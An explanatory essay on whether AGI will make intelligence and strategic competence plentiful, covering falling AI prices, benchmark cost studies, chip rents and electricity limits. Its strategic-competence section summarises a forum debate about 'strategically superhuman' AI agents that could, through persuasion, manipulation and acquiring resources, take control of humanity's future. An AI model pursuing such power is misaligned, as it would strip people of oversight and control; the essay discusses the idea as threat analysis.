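# Whether intelligence and strategic competence will remain scarce after artificial general intelligence

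## What it would mean for intelligence and strategic competence to stop being scarce

The heads of some of the largest AI companies expect machines to make skilled thinking cheap and plentiful. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He reasoned that once machines build the data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), meaning millions of copies of an AI model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

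Altman borrowed the phrase "too cheap to meter" from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who used it in 1954 to describe the electricity he thought the next generation would enjoy. Electricity never became that cheap. People have argued since about whether Strauss meant nuclear fission or the still secret work on fusion. Thomas Wellock went through Strauss's papers for *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and found no sign that he had fusion in mind. Power companies disowned the slogan early. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Similarly, where analysis is a small part of what it costs to get something done, making analysis free leaves most of the cost in place.

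Altman knows the precedent. Speaking to investors in March 2026, he said that the phrase "didn't quite work" for energy, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* (2026). In the same appearance he predicted that people would buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water. (Strauss had also compared his electricity to water, as an example of something too cheap to meter.)

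*The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) combines the two slogans, so that the country of geniuses produces the intelligence too cheap to meter. But Altman's claim is about price, while Amodei's is about how capable the machines are and how many can run at once. Amodei's claim leaves open who can use them. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he imagines the country as 50 million people and asks what a state's national security adviser should fear from it. One fear is that a dictator or a rogue company controls all 50 million, which would leave intelligence as scarce as ever for everyone else.

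### Four questions in one

A thing is scarce when it is limited relative to the uses people have for it, so that using more in one place means giving something up elsewhere. Even cheap bread is scarce, because the flour and oven time that go into one loaf cannot go into another. The marginal cost of bread is what a bakery with an oven already in place spends on the flour, gas and labor for one more loaf. If that cost halves and the price of bread falls with it, people eat more bread and want more butter, so butter, which is a complement to bread, gains value. Crackers lose value because they are a substitute, something people can eat instead of bread.

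Much of the argument about AI and work concerns which human skills AI will make plentiful and which will stay scarce. Kirgis takes his method from the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, who observed that information uses up people's attention, so abundant information makes attention scarce. Abundant intelligence should likewise make something else the limiting factor. Amodei makes the same point with the example of an air force, which gains nothing from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes. He proposes that people ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a given task gains from more intelligence, and lists what might run short instead.

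The question of whether intelligence will be scarce therefore combines at least four questions: whether it is cheap, whether everyone can get it, whether more of it still helps, and whether it gives an advantage over others who also have it.

Suppose the owner of the bakery wants to know whether to open a second shop, and where. A consultant would have charged, say, $20,000 for a study. An AI model now does one of the same quality for $20. She may not be able to get the best advice, because the developer of the strongest model may offer it only to selected customers, and a supermarket chain across town may be one of them. She can afford a hundred more studies, but they would hardly help, because she would still need a lease, a second head baker, and a few months of trading from a market stall to learn who walks past. The other bakery in town has also paid $20 and learned about the same vacant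 corner. The two bakeries bid up the rent, so much of the value of the advice goes to the landlord.

Her answers are yes, partly, no and no. They would differ in other cases. If the studies had told both bakeries how to waste less flour, both would have gained, though neither would have had an edge over the other. If the advice had still cost $20,000 and only the chain could afford it, the high price would have given the chain an edge.

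Altman treats price and access as separate aims. *The Gentle Singularity* calls for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that is cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and any one of these aims could fail while the other two are met. Even a low marginal cost does not guarantee a low price. When demand exceeds the supply of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, sellers must charge more or turn customers away, as Gizmodo explained in its account of Altman's remarks. At the same event, Altman warned that only the rich will have access if there is not enough AI to go round, as The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) reported.

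"Cheap" also has to be defined relative to a standard of capability. The price at fixed capability is the cost of getting a task done to a set standard, whichever model does it. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman wrote that this price falls about tenfold a year. It is different from the price of a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time. He also wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means that each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources by the same factor. If one step is the gain from a tenfold increase in resources, and prices loosely follow resources, then after a year the old standard costs a tenth of what it did, and a model one step better costs what the old one used to.

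On those assumptions, the baker, who is content with a fixed standard, soon pays almost nothing. A firm that must always have the best available keeps paying as much as before, and pays more if it wants to advance faster than one step a year. Altman also thinks that the value of each further step rises steeply, and he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He hopes everyone will have "unlimited genius" at their disposal, but his premises fit a world in which ordinary competence is nearly free and the best available stays expensive.

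### What counts as artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as skilled people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has similarly described it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this definition but rejects it because it measures everything against humans and leaves out physical tasks such as walking. Those are fair objections to the word "general", but they matter less for a question about scarcity, which concerns the future price of human mental work.

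Whether the same machines count as AGI depends on the definition. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. In George Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google says that AGI came with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could be applied to almost anything. Musser himself treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow.

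*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, asking whether an AI can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" on tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. The systems they tested did not pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of definitions, explains that the standard requires parity across the full range of cognitive abilities, while the systems combined great knowledge with serious gaps, notably in storing long-term memories. That result concerns models from 2025 and doesn't show whether Astra would pass. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, complains that one person can now use "AGI" to mean an existing chatbot with tools, another an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a third a conscious replica of the brain.

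OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that economic value depends on what people want and can get elsewhere. A translator does not become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates. The objection is especially strong when the question is scarcity. If AI makes translation almost free, translation will count for little in the total of economically valuable work, and the test will shift towards whatever machines still do badly, so progress in AI could make AGI, defined this way, harder to reach.

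Brock's main complaint is that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts at all. An IQ score places a person relative to a reference group, and someone who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of someone who scores 70. If Brock is right, Altman's logarithmic equation has no proper unit for intelligence. Scarcity can still be defined by tasks, since one can count how many contracts a dollar gets reviewed to a stated standard without measuring intelligence. But the complaint is a useful warning that "more intelligence" can mean more copies of a model, more hours of work from each copy, or a better model. The baker who gains nothing from a hundred extra studies might still gain from one study by a model that notices something the others all missed.

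### Strategic competence

Strategic competence is skill at choosing and pursuing large aims over long periods in a world of other agents. It includes predicting those agents, winning their cooperation, gathering resources and changing plans. It may not become abundant at the same rate as other mental work. The definition draws on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an early-2025 post by the forum user benwr, who wanted to identify the point at which humanity would lose control of its future to AI agents. Benwr thought AGI was a poor marker for that point because the term is deliberately neutral about which abilities matter, and proposed watching instead for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world.

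The skills in question are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. At present, benwr argues, they include at least:

- modelling and predicting the world in some broad domain, and above all predicting individual people and groups;
- social skill, which covers persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions;
- planning and acquiring resources on a scale of years, with the ability to adjust as circumstances change.

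An agent with these skills can do without many others. For example, it does not need to be able to turn a Rubik's cube by hand if it can pay or persuade someone else to do it. So a strategically superhuman agent might appear before AGI, on most definitions of AGI. AGI could also come first. Benwr allows that a system that improves itself very quickly might fall short in strategy because it has had little chance to learn from interacting with people.

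The post treats strategic ability as dependent on an agent's position and resources. One commenter raised the case of a small agent on a laptop whose abilities nobody has limited and whose goals nobody has checked, but which has little money and achieves little. Surely, he objected, its existence would not mean that humanity had lost. Benwr replied that such an agent does not qualify, because the standard is taking strategic action, which requires more than reasoning well about strategy. An AI sealed inside a simulated world, with no effect on the outside, has no strategic power however well it thinks. The laptop agent would count only if it had the means to rival the most capable human groups. The commenter accepted this only in part. He suggested that even those groups are not so powerful without large resources, while an AI that was better at strategy than people and had $10 billion to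 spend could do a fair amount of damage.

Counting resources as part of strategic competence makes sense for benwr's purpose, which is to identify when an agent becomes dangerous. For a question about scarcity, it comes close to deciding the answer in advance, because money, allies and official positions are limited, and a competence that includes holding them can never be plentiful. It is cleaner to separate skill from means and treat means as a complement to skill. Strategic competence is then whatever would let one agent get further than another that starts with the same money, contacts and legal powers. An AI could make that skill plentiful while leaving the power to use it in few hands, so that many people would be like the baker who has perfect advice but no credit.

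Another commenter noticed that the standard for superhuman strategy rises if people use AI to get better at strategy, because an agent must then beat the improved human groups. AI might never meet that standard, however powerful it became. Benwr agreed and remarked that human strategic capacity changes anyway, as when the invention of crowdfunding made new kinds of coordination possible. The commenter replied that, in that case, keeping people ahead of the machines looks like the most obvious way to avoid the danger. Benwr granted that this was possible in principle but did not have much hope for it, because AI agents could copy most of what made people stronger, except for changes to human bodies and brains, such as implants that connect a brain to a computer.

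Their disagreement depends on whether the help that AI gives to people stays with people. If it does not, the moving line offers little protection. Either way, benwr's measure is relative. If everyone's strategy improved tenfold, nobody would move up the ranking, so a test of who is best at strategy cannot show whether good strategy has become common.

Strategic competence differs from general problem-solving because it involves people who react. A competitor, a voter or a trade union may respond to a plan, or even to a rumour of one, whereas a theorem does not change when someone tries to prove it. The planner also often learns only years later whether the plan worked. Amodei's definition of powerful AI does not clearly separate the two abilities. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he lists biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing, followed by "etc.", although he does expect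 the system to direct people and to outdo the best humans at every task it can perform remotely. In 2026 he described 50 million geniuses more capable than any "Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". Including statesmanship greatly extends the claim, and skill at proving theorems is weak evidence of skill at statesmanship.

A strategist picks achievable aims that serve some further purpose. Judging whether that purpose is worth serving takes wisdom about ends, which is distinct from strategic competence. Altman's prediction that "correctly deciding what to do" will have huge value covers both, but machines might supply one without the other. Benwr's post separates them. It says that strategically capable agents can be built safely if their goals are compatible with human interests or if people limit what they can do. That choice makes sense only if an agent can have all the skills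 on the list and still have the wrong goals.

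## How fast the price of machine intelligence is falling

AI companies charge software developers by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one, with separate rates for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. Buyers can't predict the cost of a job from the price per token alone, because one model may write ten times as much as another before reaching an answer, or may never reach one. To track the price of a fixed level of capability, researchers pick a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and find the cheapest model that achieves it at each date.

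Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tracked how quickly the price of reaching set scores fell on six benchmarks over about three years. One of these milestones was the 33% that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It is a low milestone, because each question has four options and guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. A year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku got the same score at 50 cents, and by the end of 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents. The fitted trend for this milestone is a fall of 40 times a year. Trends for the other milestones ranged from 9 to 900 times a year. The fastest falls came in the final year of the data, so Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

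Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, arrived at a much slower fall of about 5 to 10 times a year. They took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks, covering science (GPQA Diamond again), competition mathematics and software engineering. They multiplied these by archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, which gave the dollar cost of running each model through each test. For their main estimate they dropped any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, since a sensible buyer would ignore it. Then they fitted this equation to each benchmark:

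log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

Logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and c is the rate at which cost changes at a fixed score. With natural logarithms and time in years, cost falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. That factor was 5.3 for science, 11.7 for mathematics and 4.7 for software engineering. The 90% interval runs from 2.4 to 11.5 for science and from 0.7 to 32 for software engineering, where only 13 data points remained. The software engineering data are therefore consistent with no fall in price.

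### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between the two studies arises because Epoch AI compared prices per token, while Gundlach and colleagues compared the price of finishing the test. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, became more common during the period. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses four times as many tokens, finishing the test costs twice as much. The dates matter too, because Epoch AI's data reach back to the first years of commercial chatbots, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Gundlach and colleagues also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

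Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower figure. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the fall in price at very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year and acknowledges that the earlier study did not account for reasoning models. For example, on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year.

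Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes of the fall in price. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should hold its price close to the cost of the chips, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. On science and mathematics, open-weight models became a little under five times cheaper each year. After removing hardware improvements, better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 per year. This broad category includes better training data and the use of large models to train small ones. They attributed the additional fall in proprietary models' prices to competition. This matters for forecasts because price cuts that come from shrinking profit margins must stop once the margins reach zero.

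An older estimate is that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which means about 43% more performance per dollar. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 49% a year since 2023. At these rates, better chips alone would take about six years to make a task ten times cheaper.

The fall was also uneven across levels of ability. When Gundlach and colleagues sorted models by their science scores, the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31 times a year and the cost of reaching the lowest only 1.7 times. Such differences compound quickly. Suppose that an AI system can do some task today for $10,000:

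| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | $5,880 | $3,460 | $2,040 |
| 5 times | $2,000 | $400 | $80 |
| 10 times | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| 31 times | $323 | $10 | $0.34 |

If a person would do the same task for $1,000, the machine matches that price after one year if its price falls tenfold a year, and after about 17 months if it falls fivefold. So a high price when a capability first appears may protect human workers only briefly. The drop in the price of the baker's study from $20,000 to $20 would take three years at the faster rate and a little over four at the slower one.

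### The price of the best available performance

Costs have been rising for a buyer who always wants the highest score. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while prices fall. In their example, the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold, but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much inference, so the record costs ten times as much as before. The estimate rests on only the handful of models that held a record on each benchmark. Still, it is less favourable than Altman's assumptions, under which a firm could stay at the frontier for a constant sum if it advanced only one step a year.

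Some of the progress in headline scores therefore came from heavier spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on the science questions improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software engineering. Within about three months, a model with a 10-cent budget could match mathematics results that had previously cost a dollar.

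Tracking the price of a fixed capability also leaves out things that earlier models couldn't do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes each model by a curve that relates its score to the money spent. METR sees some reason to believe that new models make the most difference at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Those scores have no earlier price to compare, so the price of a fixed score would capture all of the progress only if new models merely reached old scores for less money.

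Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shows both trends. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found in September that Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the firm's main index at maximum effort, compared with 62 for its predecessor, Fable 5. Basic token prices had not changed, and Anthropic had cut the price of rereading stored text by 75%. But the average cost per task (the cost of running the whole index divided by the number of tasks) rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as much. At a slightly lower effort setting, Fable 5.1 scored 65 for $2.72 a task, so a customer could beat Fable 5's score for less than Fable 5 had cost. The one extra point at maximum effort cost another $1.04 per task. The previous record was 63, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at $2.34 a task, so beating the record cost more at either setting.

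The pattern seems to have continued with Fable 5.2 in November. The token price fell 20%, while the cost per task at maximum effort roughly doubled, according to CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud spending.

At the end of 2026, Anthropic's list price for Fable 5.2 is $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written (*Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Its cheapest model in the same generation, GPT-6 Luna, has standard rates of 10 cents and 50 cents, one-eightieth of Astra's. Anthropic doubles the price of Fable 5.2 for customers who want answers up to two and a half times faster.

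Prices for the strongest models have also fallen. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at $10 and $50, less than half the price of its earlier Claude Mythos Preview. But the pressure to cut prices is stronger for the cheapest models. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by about 80% and its mid-range model by 20%, and left the price of its strongest model unchanged. The article also notes growing pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

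The Decoder reported that on one index of strategy and operations tasks, Fable 5 cost $3.48 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, cost 3 cents. Fable 5 scored 12 points higher. Few buyers would pay a hundred times more for that lead on routine work, but $3.48 is trivial when a bad plan could cost a firm millions.

### Whether an hour of AI work is becoming more expensive

Rising costs at the frontier would matter most if they approached human wages. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that for some models they already had. He started from METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For software work, the horizon had grown from a few seconds to a few hours in seven years. Over the same period, Ord noted, model size had grown about 4,000-fold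 and the number of tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold.

If horizons and costs both triple, the cost of AI relative to people stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, Ord wrote, the record results start to resemble Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than what is practical. He therefore defined an "hourly" cost as the cost of running a model on a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the hours the task would take a person.

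Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI models from a METR chart that plots each model's horizon, the length of task at which it fails half the time, against the money spent. The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour. At their cheapest points, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. The hourly cost rose with the length of the task. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

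Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but he listed several weaknesses. The chart covered few models, the correlation at the cheapest points was weak, and he had not plotted hourly cost against release date. METR also appeared to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from the prices of an older one, so the figures for o3 and GPT-5 could be several times too high. In its reply, Epoch AI pointed out that the chart could not show how much cheaper the same ability became over time, because every model in the comparison was among the best when it came out.

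A more direct challenge came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. A reader commenting on the group's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggested checking whether inference costs double faster than time horizons do. A detailed reply to Ord, published on the group's blog and the forum LessWrong in 2026, made a similar check using METR's public records of individual runs.

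The paper divides the cost of each successful run by what a person would have cost on the same task. Near the 50% horizon, this ratio was about 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The paper then caps spending, counting a task only if the model completed it for less than a given fraction of the human cost. The horizon doubled about every three months without a cap, and every 3.0 to 3.3 months with caps from a quarter down to one thirty-second of the human cost. At Ord's rate for engineers, the tightest cap allows $3.75 for each hour of human work.

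The two analyses differ because Ord's chart uses a maximum budget per task. A model raises its horizon partly by completing a few tasks much longer than the horizon itself, and the budget has to cover those tasks. For GPT-5, Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. In METR's records, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. The objection seems right, since Ord's figure is a spending limit rather than the amount spent.

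The reply relies mainly on successful runs, and at any given length models may succeed mostly on the tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failures raised the ratios for some of OpenAI's early reasoning models but changed them little for most others. The costs are also estimates based on total token counts, because METR's records do not separate tokens read from tokens written. These problems make the 3% figure rough, but they would have to get steadily worse from one model to the next to hide a rising trend.

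A buyer also pays for failed attempts. If each attempt costs 3% of the human price and half of them succeed, a finished task costs about 6% of that price on average, provided the buyer can tell which attempts failed. METR scores its tasks against known standards, so its records don't indicate what an ordinary firm would pay for that checking.

### Research calculations for under three dollars

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) puts a price on expert work, using 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring specialty much longer. One problem is to redo a published calculation about black holes in four dimensions instead of five. The solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. The researchers gave five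 AI agents web search and programming tools, but no human hints, and ran each agent once.

| Agent's model | Solved, of 50 | Tokens used (millions) | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 | $116 | $2.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 | $240 | $5.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 | $95 | $2.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 1,026 | $37 | $1.39 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 972 | $312 | $14.84 |

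(The researchers ran GLM 5.3 on a cheaper subscription. The table gives the cost at its ordinary rates.)

GPT-6 Astra had one of the highest token prices on the market, but it solved problems for less than Gemini 3.8 Flash because it used about one-sixteenth as many tokens. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an expert would cost $960 for an eight-hour day, about 400 times Astra's average of $2.33 per problem. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was even cheaper for the problems it could solve, but it missed 22 that Astra solved. No agent solved a problem that Astra missed.

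Chandra and colleagues say the problems could be solved by extending existing results with known techniques, and none was an important open question. They add that researchers must first choose a worthwhile problem and turn it into a calculation, and that agents are not yet good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. The $2.33 therefore pays for a calculation that a physicist has already chosen. Checking the answers may also cost less than expected with the best model and more with the cheap ones. The weaker models made some errors that an expert would have found obvious. In several cases where the researchers first marked Astra wrong, the mistake was in the specialists' own solutions.

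### Whether benchmarks exaggerate the fall

Many of the lowest prices are for small models. Developers often make these by distillation, training a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. Epoch AI thinks heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and fail more often on unfamiliar work. It also suspects no amount of distillation will produce a good general agent below a certain size. If so, a small model that matches GPT-4's benchmark score may be a poor replacement for GPT-4 for office work.

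The measurement method could make this worse, because picking the cheapest model that reaches a given score favours models that happen to suit that particular test. The results of Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with such an effect. The yearly fall in price was slower by almost a factor of two when they included every model instead of only the best value ones. They suggest that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed, and both explanations could be true.

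Some of the fall cannot be an illusion of this kind. Cheaper chips lower the cost of running any model, and when OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80%, customers got the same model as before. In the FrontierMath example, the earlier, more expensive result came from the small o4-mini and the cheaper one from the flagship GPT-5.2, so the lower price did not come from using a smaller model. A true fall of less than 5 times a year is quite possible for messy work, but a rate near zero would be hard to reconcile with all of these cases.

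Buyers often need prices compared at a fixed level of reliability. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. The price series from Epoch AI and from Gundlach and colleagues hold an average score constant, but not the frequency of serious mistakes, so the price of work that a firm can use without checking may be falling more slowly than either series suggests.

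## Chips, electricity and time: what cheap intelligence still depends on

The price of a finished task can fall even as chips become more expensive to rent, because the cost of an answer depends on how much a chip produces in an hour as well as on its hourly rent. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, measured the output of one NVIDIA B300 chip running DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. With basic software, the chip handled about 1,000 tokens a second. Three software changes raised that to about 14,000: spreading the model over many chips, processing prompts and generating replies on separate chips, and predicting several tokens at once.

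If the chip rents for $5 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about $1.39. If the rent doubles to $10 and output rises to 14,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost about 20 cents, a seventh of the old price, even though the chip's owner earns twice as much per hour.

Newer chips add to these gains. In the same tests, the best arrangement of NVIDIA's GB300 servers produced about 17 times as much per chip as the best arrangement of the older H100. NVIDIA advertises a cost per token 35 times lower than on its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. That figure is the seller's best case, and a firm with a different model or badly tuned software would save less.

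### How cheaper answers can raise the demand for chips

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but people found many new uses for the cheaper steam power. The same thing can happen with compute. Suppose better software halves both the compute needed per token and the price of a token. If customers then use one and a half times as many tokens, the work needs a quarter fewer chips than before. If they use three times as many, it needs 50% more chips. In this example, the Jevons effect occurs only if token use more than doubles.

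NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 that token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, according to an account of the call on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026). Meanwhile, she said, rents for NVIDIA's B300 chip had risen more than 60% since its launch, and customers were renewing long leases on older Hopper chips at up to twice the original rent. She argued that the lower token prices had increased usage, which had raised demand for compute. As evidence she cited OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, which was handling 35 times as many tokens a week as a year earlier and 3.5 times as many as three months earlier.

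If token prices fall 60%, use must grow 2.5-fold for total spending to hold steady. Use on OpenRouter grew by more than that within three months. But OpenRouter is a single platform, and some of its growth may have come from customers who previously bought tokens elsewhere. Models also improved over the period, and people would have used better models more even at unchanged prices. Kress's figures can't separate the effect of lower prices from that of better models, but they do show that token prices can fall without leaving chips idle.

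### Chip rents in 2026

Rents moved a lot in both directions during the year. MEXC's *Applied Digital, CoreWeave, Iren All Surge After Nvidia Drops a Big Number* (2026) reported that Kress said in May that H100 rents had risen 20% since January, and rents for the still older A100 nearly 15%. The same month, rents for the H200, an improved H100, fell from $7 an hour to about $4 in three weeks, according to BeInCrypto's *Nvidia's Most Important Rental Chip Just Got 40% Cheaper*, which used an index kept by Ornn, a marketplace for chip rentals.

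In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, 4.6% more than 30 days earlier, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The 29% gap between the two measures in the same week is a good reason not to read much into a small change in either. Rent for the newer B200 rose too much over the autumn to discount in this way. It went up 48% from late August, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026).

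The rising rents of old chips are puzzling. If a new chip really produces 17 times as much as an H100 for three or four times the rent, hardly anyone should want the H100. Either many customers have work that gains much less from the new chips, or they can't get enough new chips. The second explanation seems likelier, since an analyst questioning Kress on the November call assumed that demand still exceeded supply.

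A week after she spoke, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks, according to a summary of the report by the Chinese news service Cailianshe, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SpaceX, which rents out chips in its own data centres, cut the hourly price of small clusters from about $15 a chip to between $10 and $12. Parekh notes that Anthropic and Google already paid about that much, so SpaceX had mainly given up the premium it charged small customers. Anthropic also chose not to renew a lease on some 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others at about $5 an hour when the going rate was $6.53. According to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said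 in early December that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers they did not need.

Only part of this suggests weaker demand for computing. Cailianshe gives two main causes. A new American rule stopped Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centres abroad, which left more chips for the American market. Borrowing had also become more expensive and data centres were running late, so AI companies ordered fewer chips than they otherwise would have. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, confirmed the price cut but said large clusters for training models were still getting more expensive. B200 rents fell about 9% from early November but remained well above their August level.

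Supply is also growing quickly. In June, JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026. If demand grew more slowly than supply, chip rents could fall a long way, which would give the price of a token a second reason to fall.

### Electricity and buildings

A chip is of little use without a powered building to house it, so computing can be scarce even when there is a surplus of chips. When Kress was asked how NVIDIA decides which customers get scarce chips, she talked about land, power and buildings. The company wants to know whether a customer can plug the machines in during the quarter they arrive.

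The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, up from about 485 in 2025. AI accounts for roughly three-quarters of the increase, according to *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The agency says several constraints are slowing growth, including slow grid connections and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the local grids can supply, and some will never be built.

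Electricity use that doubles in five years grows by about 15% a year, much more slowly than the price of a task is falling. But doubling electricity use can far more than double the amount of machine thinking if each unit of electricity yields many times more tokens than before, as it has with recent chips.

Electricity limits AI much more through its availability than through its price. Kress described to investors a hypothetical data centre that draws one gigawatt and earns close to $50 billion a year. Running it continuously takes 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which at 8 cents each would cost about $700 million, or 1.4% of the revenue. Kress estimated that opening the same site three months early would bring in more than $10 billion, so an operator would willingly pay several times the normal rate for power that was available immediately. Altman predicts that the cost of intelligence will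 approach the cost of electricity, but on these numbers customers pay about 70 times what the electricity costs. Most of the difference goes on chips, buildings, staff and profit, and it can shrink only if those fall too.

### Whether the demand for compute has a ceiling

Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. People usually attribute it to better manufacturing. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, in what he called a pessimistic version, "every 18 months, the value of computation halves."

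His point is that supply and demand set a price together. If there had been endless equally valuable uses for computing, buyers would have bid each new batch of chips back up to the original price, and the chip makers would have kept the gains as profit. Instead the price fell, because people met their most valuable uses first and put the additional computing to less valuable ones. This fits a finding by the economist Charles Jones, which Patel mentioned, that the share of the economy spent on computing has been shrinking even though the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold.

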